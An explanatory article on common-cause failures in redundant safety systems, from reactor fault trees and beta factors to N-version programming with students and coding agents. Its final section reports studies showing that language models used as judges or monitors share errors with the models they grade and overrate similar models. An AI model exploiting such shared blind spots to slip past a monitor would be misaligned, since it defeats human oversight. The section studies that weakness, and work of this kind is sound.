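A binary decision diagram avoids the shortcuts by splitting the calculation on one event at a time. In the pump example, the accident is certain if the supply fails and has a probability of 1% if the supply works. The total is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%. The method is exact if the basic failures are independent, but the diagram for a large tree can be too big for the computer's memory.

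### Errors in reactor studies

Epstein and Rauzy used binary decision diagrams to calculate all 181 accident sequences in a large nuclear model, and compared the results with those from cut sets. The cut-set method gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. Epstein and Rauzy warn against drawing definitive conclusions from one model, but they consider the finding enough to justify concern.

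Part of their criticism is that only some of the errors are cautious. The rare-event sum overstates the risk, but analysts also discard cut sets below a chosen probability to keep the list manageable, which understates it. Suppose an analyst keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of one in a billion each, and discards a million with a probability of one in 100 billion each. The ones she keeps add up to 1 in a million and the ones she discards add up to 10 in a million, but inspecting the list she kept wouldn't reveal this.

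The overstatement was large at the Leibstadt nuclear power plant in Switzerland. In *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms*, Zvoncek and Nusbaumer (2018) recalculated the plant's risk with binary decision diagrams instead of the minimal-cut upper bound, and the estimated frequency of core damage fell by 33.5%, from 1.55 to 1.03 per million years. They also changed how they counted the safety systems that work, so the choice of formula may not explain the whole reduction.

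The estimated risk from earthquakes fell by 43.2%, but the estimate for transients, which are disturbances in the plant's normal operation, fell by only 5.5%. Earthquakes' share of the total risk dropped from 63% to 52%. A manager who used the older figures to decide where to spend money would have overestimated the value of protecting against earthquakes.

Earthquake risk is difficult to quantify because strong shaking makes many parts likely to fail, and the same likely failures appear in many cut sets. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026), in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*, describe how the RiskSpectrum software handles this by using a binary decision diagram for the most important cut sets and the upper bound for the rest. In a severe earthquake, the remaining cut sets may still make up a large part of the total, so they propose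 grouping these into blocks and inserting the blocks into the diagram. They add that precision matters less in such cases, since if the chance of core damage after an earthquake is 80%, an estimate of 100% is only a quarter too high.

An error of a third may seem minor beside the uncertainty in the data. The NRC handbook says that failure rates need only be of the right order of magnitude, and that extreme precision in a fault tree "is not believed". It describes the assumption that basic failures are independent as a much greater concern. If every minimal cut set contains at least two failures, dependence can make the true risk much higher than the calculated one. The handbook describes such results as useful for comparing designs, but not for estimating the actual risk. A binary decision diagram that treats the basic failures as independent has the same weakness.

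### Integrity levels in car safety

Car makers use a version of the product rule that involves no probabilities. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. QM, the level below A, requires only ordinary quality management. Higher levels require more rigorous development, which costs more.

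ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011) lets designers split one requirement into two with lower levels if each of the two can meet the original requirement alone and they are "sufficiently independent". For instance, a level D requirement can become two level B requirements.

Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, write the levels as numbers, with QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. In each split below, the two new levels add up to the old one.

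Adding levels works like multiplying probabilities if the levels are roughly logarithmic. As an illustration, suppose level A means a 1 in 10 chance of failure, B means 1 in 100, C means 1 in 1,000 and D means 1 in 10,000. Two independent B parts then fail together 1 time in 10,000, which is level D. These probabilities show how much each split relies on independence. The last column gives the upper Fréchet bound.

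| Original level | Split | Sum | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | D + QM | 4 + 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| D | C + A | 3 + 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| D | B + B | 2 + 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| C | C + QM | 3 + 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | B + A | 2 + 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| B | A + A | 1 + 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

The more equal the split, the more the arithmetic depends on independence. A split into D + QM gives no credit for the second part, so the arithmetic holds under any dependence. The standard still requires independence there, which makes sense because a badly built part could disrupt the good one. Designers may also split a requirement more than once. Four A parts could replace one D part, and if they shared a fault, they could all fail together as often as 1 time in 10.

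Cost can favour the equal split. Azevedo and colleagues built a tool that finds a system's minimal cut sets, then assigns the levels. A failure that can cause the hazard by itself gets the hazard's full level, while failures that cause it only together can share the level between them. The tool ranks the options by cost. Azevedo and colleagues assumed costs of 10 for A, 20 for B, 40 for C and 50 for D, because anecdotal evidence suggested that the biggest jump is from B to C. With these costs, B + B comes to 40, while C + A and D + QM each come to 50. The cheapest way to meet level D is therefore the one that relies most on independence, which they acknowledge is difficult to prove.

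The logarithmic reading is only approximate. The Delegation Risk Framework's online guide *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)* lists the same failure-rate target, 10⁻⁷, for levels B and C, and 10⁻⁸ for D. Splitting a requirement leaves the standard's targets for random hardware failures unchanged. D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who took part in developing the standard, explain in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that the method is meant for systematic failures, such as design mistakes and software bugs. They found that companies didn't always apply it as intended. Engineers' probabilities are least reliable for systematic failures, so the assumption of independence is particularly hard to check.

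The standard partly protects against this. Installing the same device or software twice generally doesn't justify a lower level, because both copies can contain the same mistake. If the parts aren't independent enough, both keep the original level. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), added guidance on analysing dependent failures, including an annex on identifying them. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) applies the same condition to automated driving.

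### Causes missing from the tree

Boolean reduction can correct for a shared power supply only if the analyst has included the supply in the tree. Suppose she knows from test records that each pump fails to deliver water 19% of the time, but doesn't know that the pumps share a supply. Her tree has two basic events and one minimal cut set, and every method of calculation gives a 3.6% chance that both pumps fail. Boolean reduction doesn't change this result, because no event appears twice in the tree.

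Both the NRC handbook and its NASA successor warn that a fault tree contains only the faults the analyst considers credible or realistic. A tree for Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 could have shown three separate engine failures under an AND gate without including the missing oil seals that caused all three. The calculated risk will be too low if the tree leaves out a cause and too high if it leaves out a safeguard.

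Analysts can use the cut sets to decide where to look for a missing cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise them to be suspicious when a cut set consists of identical parts, such as several valves of the same type, because one manufacturing defect could disable them all. Analysts can then add the defect to the tree as a basic event. Reactor analysts add an allowance, based on past failures, for shared causes they can't name.

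## How are shared causes put into numbers?

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400, was the first large attempt to allow for shared causes in a reactor study. According to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, launched the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen of MIT. More than 50 people used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a core melt, so they had to decide how often supposedly separate parts would fail together.

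### The square-root method in WASH-1400

Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of joint failures in two ways. For the lower estimate they assumed that the parts failed independently, and for the upper estimate that the parts tended to fail together. They then took the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) examined this method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Their main example is the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, all fail to go in. Each rod has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing.

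1. In the lower model the rods are independent, so the chance that all three fail is 1 in 10,000 cubed, or 10⁻¹².
2. In the upper model, all three rods fail on 1% of the occasions when one does. The chance is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶.
3. The geometric mean is √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶), or 10⁻⁹, which is one in a billion.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower figure absurdly low and saw no reason to think that the true value lay midway between the two figures on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the geometric mean.

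An analyst who is unsure which of the two models is right should weight each result by the probability that its model is correct, and add the weighted results. She would get one in a billion, the same answer as the square root, only if she gave the upper model a probability of 0.1%. Nothing in the example justifies so much confidence that the rods are independent.

The team defended the square root by assuming that the uncertainty was log-normal, meaning that it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The resulting figure is the median, though Lewis and colleagues call it the average. If the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lower figure and a 5% chance of being above the upper one, the average is about 7 in a million, which is higher than the upper figure.

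Experience also suggested that WASH-1400 was too optimistic about emergency shutdowns. NRC staff knew of one failure in 659 reactor-years, when a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany showed that the shutdown system did not work. With monthly tests, a failure goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is broken when needed is about 6 in 100,000. According to Lewis and colleagues, this is four to five times the study's estimate.

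For the three parts that each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1% if they are independent and can be at most 10%. The geometric mean of these two figures is 1%. This happens to be close to the 1.7% for the pumps that share the weather, but the geometric mean would be 1% for any three such parts, whether they were in one room or in three different countries.

Erdmann, Fullwood and colleagues (1977), in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, found that the team behind the draft study looked for shared causes throughout but never developed a systematic procedure for finding them. Lewis and colleagues also judged the treatment of common-cause failures inadequate. They couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, because the study also gave too little credit to operators who improvise in an emergency. But they were certain that the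 study understated the uncertainty.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues called it the most serious accident at any American commercial reactor of the usual water-cooled type. The builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart, which are meant to prevent a fire in one cable tray from disabling both a safety system and its backup.

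The reactor had eleven relief valves to keep the pressure low. Seven failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The only pump then supplying water to the reactor was meant for driving the control rods and was too small to do the job for long. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

If each valve had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all eleven failing would be 1 in 100 billion. But the last four valves ran on compressed air from the same tank, which emptied because the operators had to keep opening the valves.

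The WASH-1400 team later calculated the probability that the last four valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor needed more water. They got 63% by assuming that the valves failed at random times, with an average of five and a half hours. Lewis and colleagues objected that a tank of air doesn't run out at a random time. By the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol would have about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

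They concluded that the main protection against common-cause failures must come from dealing with the events that start them, such as fires, floods, earthquakes and human error. Most of these events are known and can be listed. Fire didn't stand out as an important cause of accidents in WASH-1400.

### The beta factor

The beta factor, β, is the share of a part's failures that come from causes shared with the other parts in its group. In the simplest model, a shared cause always disables the whole group. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, credit the beta-factor method to Fleming, who introduced it in 1975.

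Suppose β is 0.1 for the three parts with a 10% chance of failing. A tenth of each part's failures are then shared, so a shared cause disables all three parts 1% of the time. In the remaining 99% of cases, each part fails independently with a probability of 9.1%, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that all three fail is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.07%

This is more than ten times the 0.1% for independent parts. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding more parts would barely reduce it.

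| Number of parts, all of which must fail | Independent | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.82% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

A fourth part would cut the risk by 90% if the parts failed independently, but it cuts the risk by about 6% when β is 0.1. For a design that already has three parts, halving β would cut the risk to 0.59%, so the designer should spend money on separating those parts rather than on a fourth.

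With shared causes, engineers are also likely to see fewer near misses that could warn them before an accident. If the three parts are independent, near misses, in which exactly two parts fail, are 27 times as common as accidents, in which all three fail. With β at 0.1, they are only about twice as common.

The model is crude for larger groups because it treats every shared failure as a failure of the whole group. Suppose that, in a group of three pumps, one pump failed alone on 90 occasions, two failed together on 5, and all three never failed together. That makes 100 pump failures, 10 of them shared, so β is 0.1. Each pump failed about 33 times, so the model would predict about three failures of the whole group rather than none.

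Kelly and Hemphill compared several methods on simulated failure records because real ones were too sparse. They found that the beta factor tended to overestimate the probability of a joint failure, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. They consider it valid for two parts and adequate for three, but its estimates increasingly too high for larger groups.

One alternative is the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock reaches every part and each part has some chance of failing from it. The freezing weather that gave each pump a 55% chance of failing was a shock of this kind. Atwood developed the model but, according to Kelly and Hemphill, found that it underestimated how often all the parts in a group fail together. He therefore added a second type of shock that always disables every part, as in the beta-factor model.

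### Alpha factors and current reactor data

Alpha factors distinguish between partial and total failures. The factor αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k parts fail. Of the 95 events in the pump records above, 90 were single failures and five were double failures, so α₁ is 94.7%, α₂ is 5.3% and α₃ is zero. A short record with no total failures doesn't show that they are impossible, so in practice analysts start with a prior, which is an estimate based on a wider set of equipment, and adjust it as records accumulate.

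An alpha factor is a fraction of failure events, whereas β is a fraction of failed parts, and the two are easy to confuse. In a group of two, each shared event adds two failed parts, so β = 2α₂ / (1 + α₂), which is nearly twice α₂ when shared failures are rare.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates based on American reactor records from 2006 to 2020. When one of a pair of motor-driven pumps fails to start, the other fails from the same cause about 1% of the time. The fraction is higher for failures caused by the pumps' surroundings. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) gives a much higher figure for extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake. The table converts these estimates into beta factors.

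| Failures in a group of two | α₂ | β |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps failing to start, all causes | 1.07% | 2.1% |
| Pumps failing to start, design causes | 1.52% | 3.0% |
| Pumps failing to start, human causes | 1.94% | 3.8% |
| Pumps failing to start, environmental causes | 3.47% | 6.7% |
| All equipment, average prior | 2.05% | 4.0% |
| All equipment, extreme environmental stress | 21.9% | 36% |

A β of 0.1 is therefore high for an ordinary pair of reactor pumps but much too low for equipment in a storm or flood. The type of equipment matters too. Ma and colleagues found that priors based only on strainers, which filter debris out of water, were two to three times as high as the general priors, while priors based only on pumps were 40% to 70% lower.

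Even a small β matters when the parts are reliable. If two pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to start, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. With a β of 2.1%, it is about 22 in a million.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Common-cause data come mostly from hardware, where a flood or a maintenance error can affect several machines. Two programs can also fail together even if they were written by people who have never met and run on unconnected computers. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained this by assuming that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

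Competent teams might write many different programs to the same specification. For each input, θ is the fraction of all these possible programs that would fail on it. An easy input has a θ near zero, and a hard one has a higher θ. Suppose two programs are chosen independently, and an input is chosen at random.

1. The probability that the first program fails is the average of θ over all inputs, written E[θ]. It is the same for the second program.
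2. For any particular input, the two programs fail independently, because the teams had no contact. The probability that both fail on it is θ × θ, or θ².
3. Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is therefore the average of θ², written E[θ²].
4. The variance of θ, written Var(θ), is the average squared distance of θ from its own average. Multiplying this out gives Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]².
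5. Rearranging gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product rule's result. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if difficulty varies at all, two independently written programs will on average fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

Suppose the programs read postcodes on envelopes, and one envelope in ten is smudged. Each program has a 55% chance of misreading a smudged postcode and a 5% chance of misreading a clean one, or 10% overall. The variance of this chance across envelopes is 0.1 × 0.45² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 0.0225. Both programs therefore misread the same postcode 0.01 + 0.0225, or 3.25%, of the time, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The arithmetic is the same as for two pumps in freezing weather.

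In the worst case, every input is either so hard that all programs fail on it or so easy that none do. If a tenth of the inputs are hard, the variance in difficulty is 0.09 and the probability that both programs fail is 10%, which is the upper Fréchet bound. One program alone would also fail 10% of the time, so adding the second doesn't reduce the risk.

The formula gives an average over the programs that might have been written, so a particular pair can do better or worse. It also applies only if the specification has no mistakes and neither team copied a bug from the other. Such faults would make the two programs' failures more dependent.

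### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, considered teams that have to use different methods, so that an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. If the difficulties are θ_A and θ_B, the probability that both programs fail is the average of θ_A × θ_B:

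P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two different methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose method A has trouble with smudged postcodes, as before, while method B reads smudges well but has trouble with joined-up handwriting. Joined-up handwriting also appears on a tenth of the envelopes, and none of those are smudged. Each method still fails 10% of the time. Both fail on:

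- 2.75% of the smudged envelopes (0.55 × 0.05);
- 2.75% of the envelopes with joined-up handwriting;
- 0.25% of the rest (0.05 × 0.05).

The overall figure is 0.75%, compared with 1% under independence and 3.25% for two programs that use method A.

Littlewood and Miller's model also gives a reason to mix methods when nobody knows which inputs are hard. The square of θ_A − θ_B can't be negative, so the average of θ_A × θ_B can't exceed the midpoint between the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². A buyer who has no reason to prefer either method will therefore do at least as well, on average, with one program of each kind as with two from a method chosen by coin toss. If the buyer knows which method is better, two programs made by that method may still do better than a mixed pair.

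The benefit of using different methods depends on the covariance between their failures, which designers can't determine from the methods alone. Two teams may use different programming languages and still misunderstand the same rare case. Experiments with separately written programs have tested this possibility.

### Uncertainty about a shared failure rate

Parts can also be dependent in an estimate even when no physical cause connects them. Apostolakis and Kaplan (1981) pointed out in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* that an analyst who is unsure of one valve's failure rate is equally unsure of the rate for an identical valve. If the rate is higher than she thinks, it is higher for both valves. Reliability analysts call this state-of-knowledge dependence.

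Let p be the unknown failure probability of each valve. If the valves would be independent for anyone who knew p, the chance that both fail is p². The analyst doesn't know p, so she has to average p² over the values she thinks possible:

P(both fail) = E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

This is the Eckhardt–Lee formula with uncertainty about the rate replacing variation between inputs. Squaring the best estimate of p leaves out the variance.

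WASH-1400 involved many uncertain rates. In the NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the team gave each failure rate as a range, which let it use rough data. But wide ranges make state-of-knowledge dependence stronger. Engineers often describe them by an error factor. A factor of 10 means that there is a 5% chance that the true rate is more than ten times the median, and a 5% chance that it is less than a tenth of it. If the uncertainty is log-normal, the chance that identical parts all fail exceeds the product of their average failure probabilities as follows:

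| Error factor | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 10 | 7.1 times | 357 times |

A computer simulation makes the same mistake if it draws a separate failure rate for each identical valve. It should draw one rate and use it for all of them.

This kind of dependence disappears as the analyst learns more, unlike dependence that comes from a shared physical cause. Suppose she has three pumps from a new manufacturer. She thinks there is a 90% chance that each pump fails 5% of the time and a 10% chance that a design fault makes each one fail 55% of the time. She should estimate a 1.7% chance that all three fail, the same as in the shared weather example. After a few dozen tests she will know which kind of pump she has, and her estimate will move close to 0.01% or 17%. In the weather example, the estimate stays at 1.7% however many tests she runs, unless she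 also knows the forecast.

### Is a borrowed beta better than none?

A fair objection is that β is often a guess. Kelly and Hemphill say the method is popular partly because an expert needs to supply only one number when there are no data. Any data usually come from other plants, and a plant with well-separated cables gets the same β as one where the builders ignored the rules.

Data on common-cause failures have become scarcer because reactors have become safer. Ma and colleagues report that American reactors had about 33 common-cause failure events a year from 1997 to 2001, but only about 3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Events in which the whole group failed completely fell from 5 a year to one every two years. With so few events, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

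The figures become very uncertain when analysts divide the events further by cause. Wishart and colleagues found that about a quarter of the entries in the cause-specific data have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. They recommend dropping every entry above 20 and, if analysts still need a number, getting it another way, such as by asking experts. The classification is also uncertain, because almost a third of the common-cause events from 2006 to 2020 involved instruments that had drifted outside their permitted settings, and such drift may not count as a failure.

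The usual reply is that leaving β out means setting it to zero, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. Suppose three parts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If β is somewhere between 1% and 10%, the chance that all three fail is between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Picking the wrong end of that range puts the estimate off by a factor of ten. Leaving β out gives 1 in a billion, which is at least 10,000 times too low.

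This is a good reason to include β, but not to trust a precise value for it. Lewis and colleagues preferred bounds to a single number when the data were poor, as long as the bounds were narrow enough to be useful and the analyst carried them through the rest of the calculation. In the example, even the lower end of the range shows that the design can't support a claim of one in a billion.

Analysts can also make β smaller by modelling known causes separately. Wishart and colleagues argue that failures from extreme environmental stress shouldn't be part of the common-cause factors, because they aren't random. If debris blocks the water intake, the analyst can treat the blockage as an initiating event and estimate how likely it is to disable each pump. She has to remove past blockages from the data behind β, or she will count them twice.

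## Do separately built safeguards fail separately?

Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that separately written programs will fail together more often than the product rule predicts, but only experiments can show how much more often. Researchers have run experiments on programs written by students and by AI coding agents. They have also measured how often different language models make the same mistakes, which matters when one model checks another. The joint failure rate was usually far higher than the product of the separate failure rates.

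### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. If the programs are reliable and fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs do fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write one program without discussing it with the others. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given size, and produced 241 yes-or-no results.

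Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 post on the Shape of Code blog, independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher, so the difference is not due to chance. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

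Some pairs of programs were almost completely dependent. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. The Californian program failed 936 times in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would have shared 0.3 failures on average.

Some of the joint failures came from the same mistake. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, but checked for only one of the two angles that indicate a straight line. But a shared mistake doesn't always lead to shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

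Different mistakes can also cause joint failures. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes one way this happens. Suppose a program answers "yes" if any of several conditions is true. A mistake about one condition can then affect the answer only on inputs where all the others are false, and those inputs are the same for every program.

Suppose two programs can fail only on the same tenth of all inputs, and unrelated mistakes make each program fail on 1% of those. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, and both fail together on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying their failure rates gives 1 in a million, which is ten times too low. The missile program combines many conditions in a way that can produce this effect, so Bishop suggests that it could be something of a worst case.

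### Critics of the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the programs came from a casual class project, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that stricter development methods would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA project that used such methods, six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages, and the 93 faults found included only two identical pairs.

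In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers hadn't tested independence, because they had counted identical faults without measuring how often the programs failed together. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had tested it on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson added that their students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, but conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard.

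The critics were right that better methods can help. According to Bishop, voting among three of the NASA programs made failures only four times rarer on average. In a later flight-control project with stricter methods, it made them about 13 times rarer. Much of the benefit comes from programs that have no faults at all. If each program has a probability p of being faultless, the probability that at least two out of three are faultless is:

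p² × (3 − 2p)

If three programs each have an independent 90% chance of being faultless, the chance that at least two are faultless is 97%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of a faultless majority is also 50%, no better than for a single program. Even when all three are faulty, a majority vote can still correct their errors, but only if they fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson's data imply that a single program failed on an average of 702 of the million inputs, while a voting group of three failed on an average of about 37. Voting therefore removed about 95% of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one input, so an engineer who relied on the product rule would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 30.

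### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software, can produce extra versions of a program with little effort. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Each combination had one attempt at the original specification, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

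| Results on a million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of three programs voting, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
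| Average failures of three programs voting, observed | about 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better than the students' individually but worse in groups of three. This comparison is rough because the two experiments drew their random inputs differently.

This is because many more of the agents' programs failed on the same input. The published counts imply that 18 of the 21 faulty programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that two others failed together on the remaining ten.

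Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For example, suppose two points are 10 units apart and the third is 1 unit to the side of their midpoint. A circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

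Using different programming languages didn't prevent the mistake. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Results for different coding tools were similar, although none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of errors about angles, where the specification was ambiguous, but the circle error looks like a plain mistake in geometry.

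They also conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, because voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The details are less encouraging:

- **The worst groups still fail 419 times.** If at least two programs in a group of three belong to the 18, they outvote the third on all 419 inputs. This applies to 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups, or 31%. These groups account for almost the whole average, since 31% of 419 is about 131.
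- **Most of the perfect groups didn't need to correct any shared weakness.** Voting produced no failures in 11,844 groups, but 10,296 of these contain at least two programs that never failed. Only the other 1,548 succeeded because their faulty programs failed on different inputs.
- **One bad program inflates the improvement.** It failed 10,469 times and contributes 218 of the 387 average failures. Without it, the average is 173 for one program and 123 for three, so voting removes 29% of the failures instead of 66%.

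A buyer who picks one of the 48 programs at random has a 56% chance of getting one that never failed in the tests. With a random group of three, the chance is 68%. This is a small improvement for running three programs instead of one.

### Voting across many programming problems

A single specification with one difficult piece of geometry may not be typical. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and combined the rest by vote in groups of three or five. A group counted as solving a problem only if its majority passed every remaining test.

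Single programs solved 88% of the problems on average, groups of three solved 90%, and groups of five solved 91%. Nogueira and colleagues estimated how much voting would have helped if the failures had been independent. The table shows what fraction of that gain the groups achieved.

| Programs in the group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
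| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different programming languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting in groups of five added about three percentage points, compared with about seven if the failures had been independent. Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference. But no pair of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS solved 98% of the problems where its program passed the basic tests, while the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%.

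The researchers also examined roughly 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them used the same mistaken approach. Programs that fail on different tests can therefore share a weakness, and a different set of tests might make them fail together.

The exact fractions may not apply to newer systems, because the study left out the largest models and some of the twelve were already old. The estimate of what independence would achieve also treats every test of a problem as equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and partly allow for it by separately analysing unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. Programs failed together even more on those inputs.

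### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade or monitor another. This is less useful if both models make the same mistakes, because the first may then accept the second's wrong answers as correct.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the paper compared 349 models. Two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but some unrelated models also agreed very often. A Google model and one from the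 company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

A weak model scores higher when its judge makes the same errors. Suppose a judge model would answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and another model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and no others. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 12 times. The judge marks those 12 answers as correct and gives the model 72 points instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

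*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models as judges of written answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

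Two groups found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. One of them, Goel and colleagues, saw this among 130 models even when they compared only models from different developers. They warn that people may rely more on AI judges just as the judges' mistakes become more alike. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so the trend may depend on the task.

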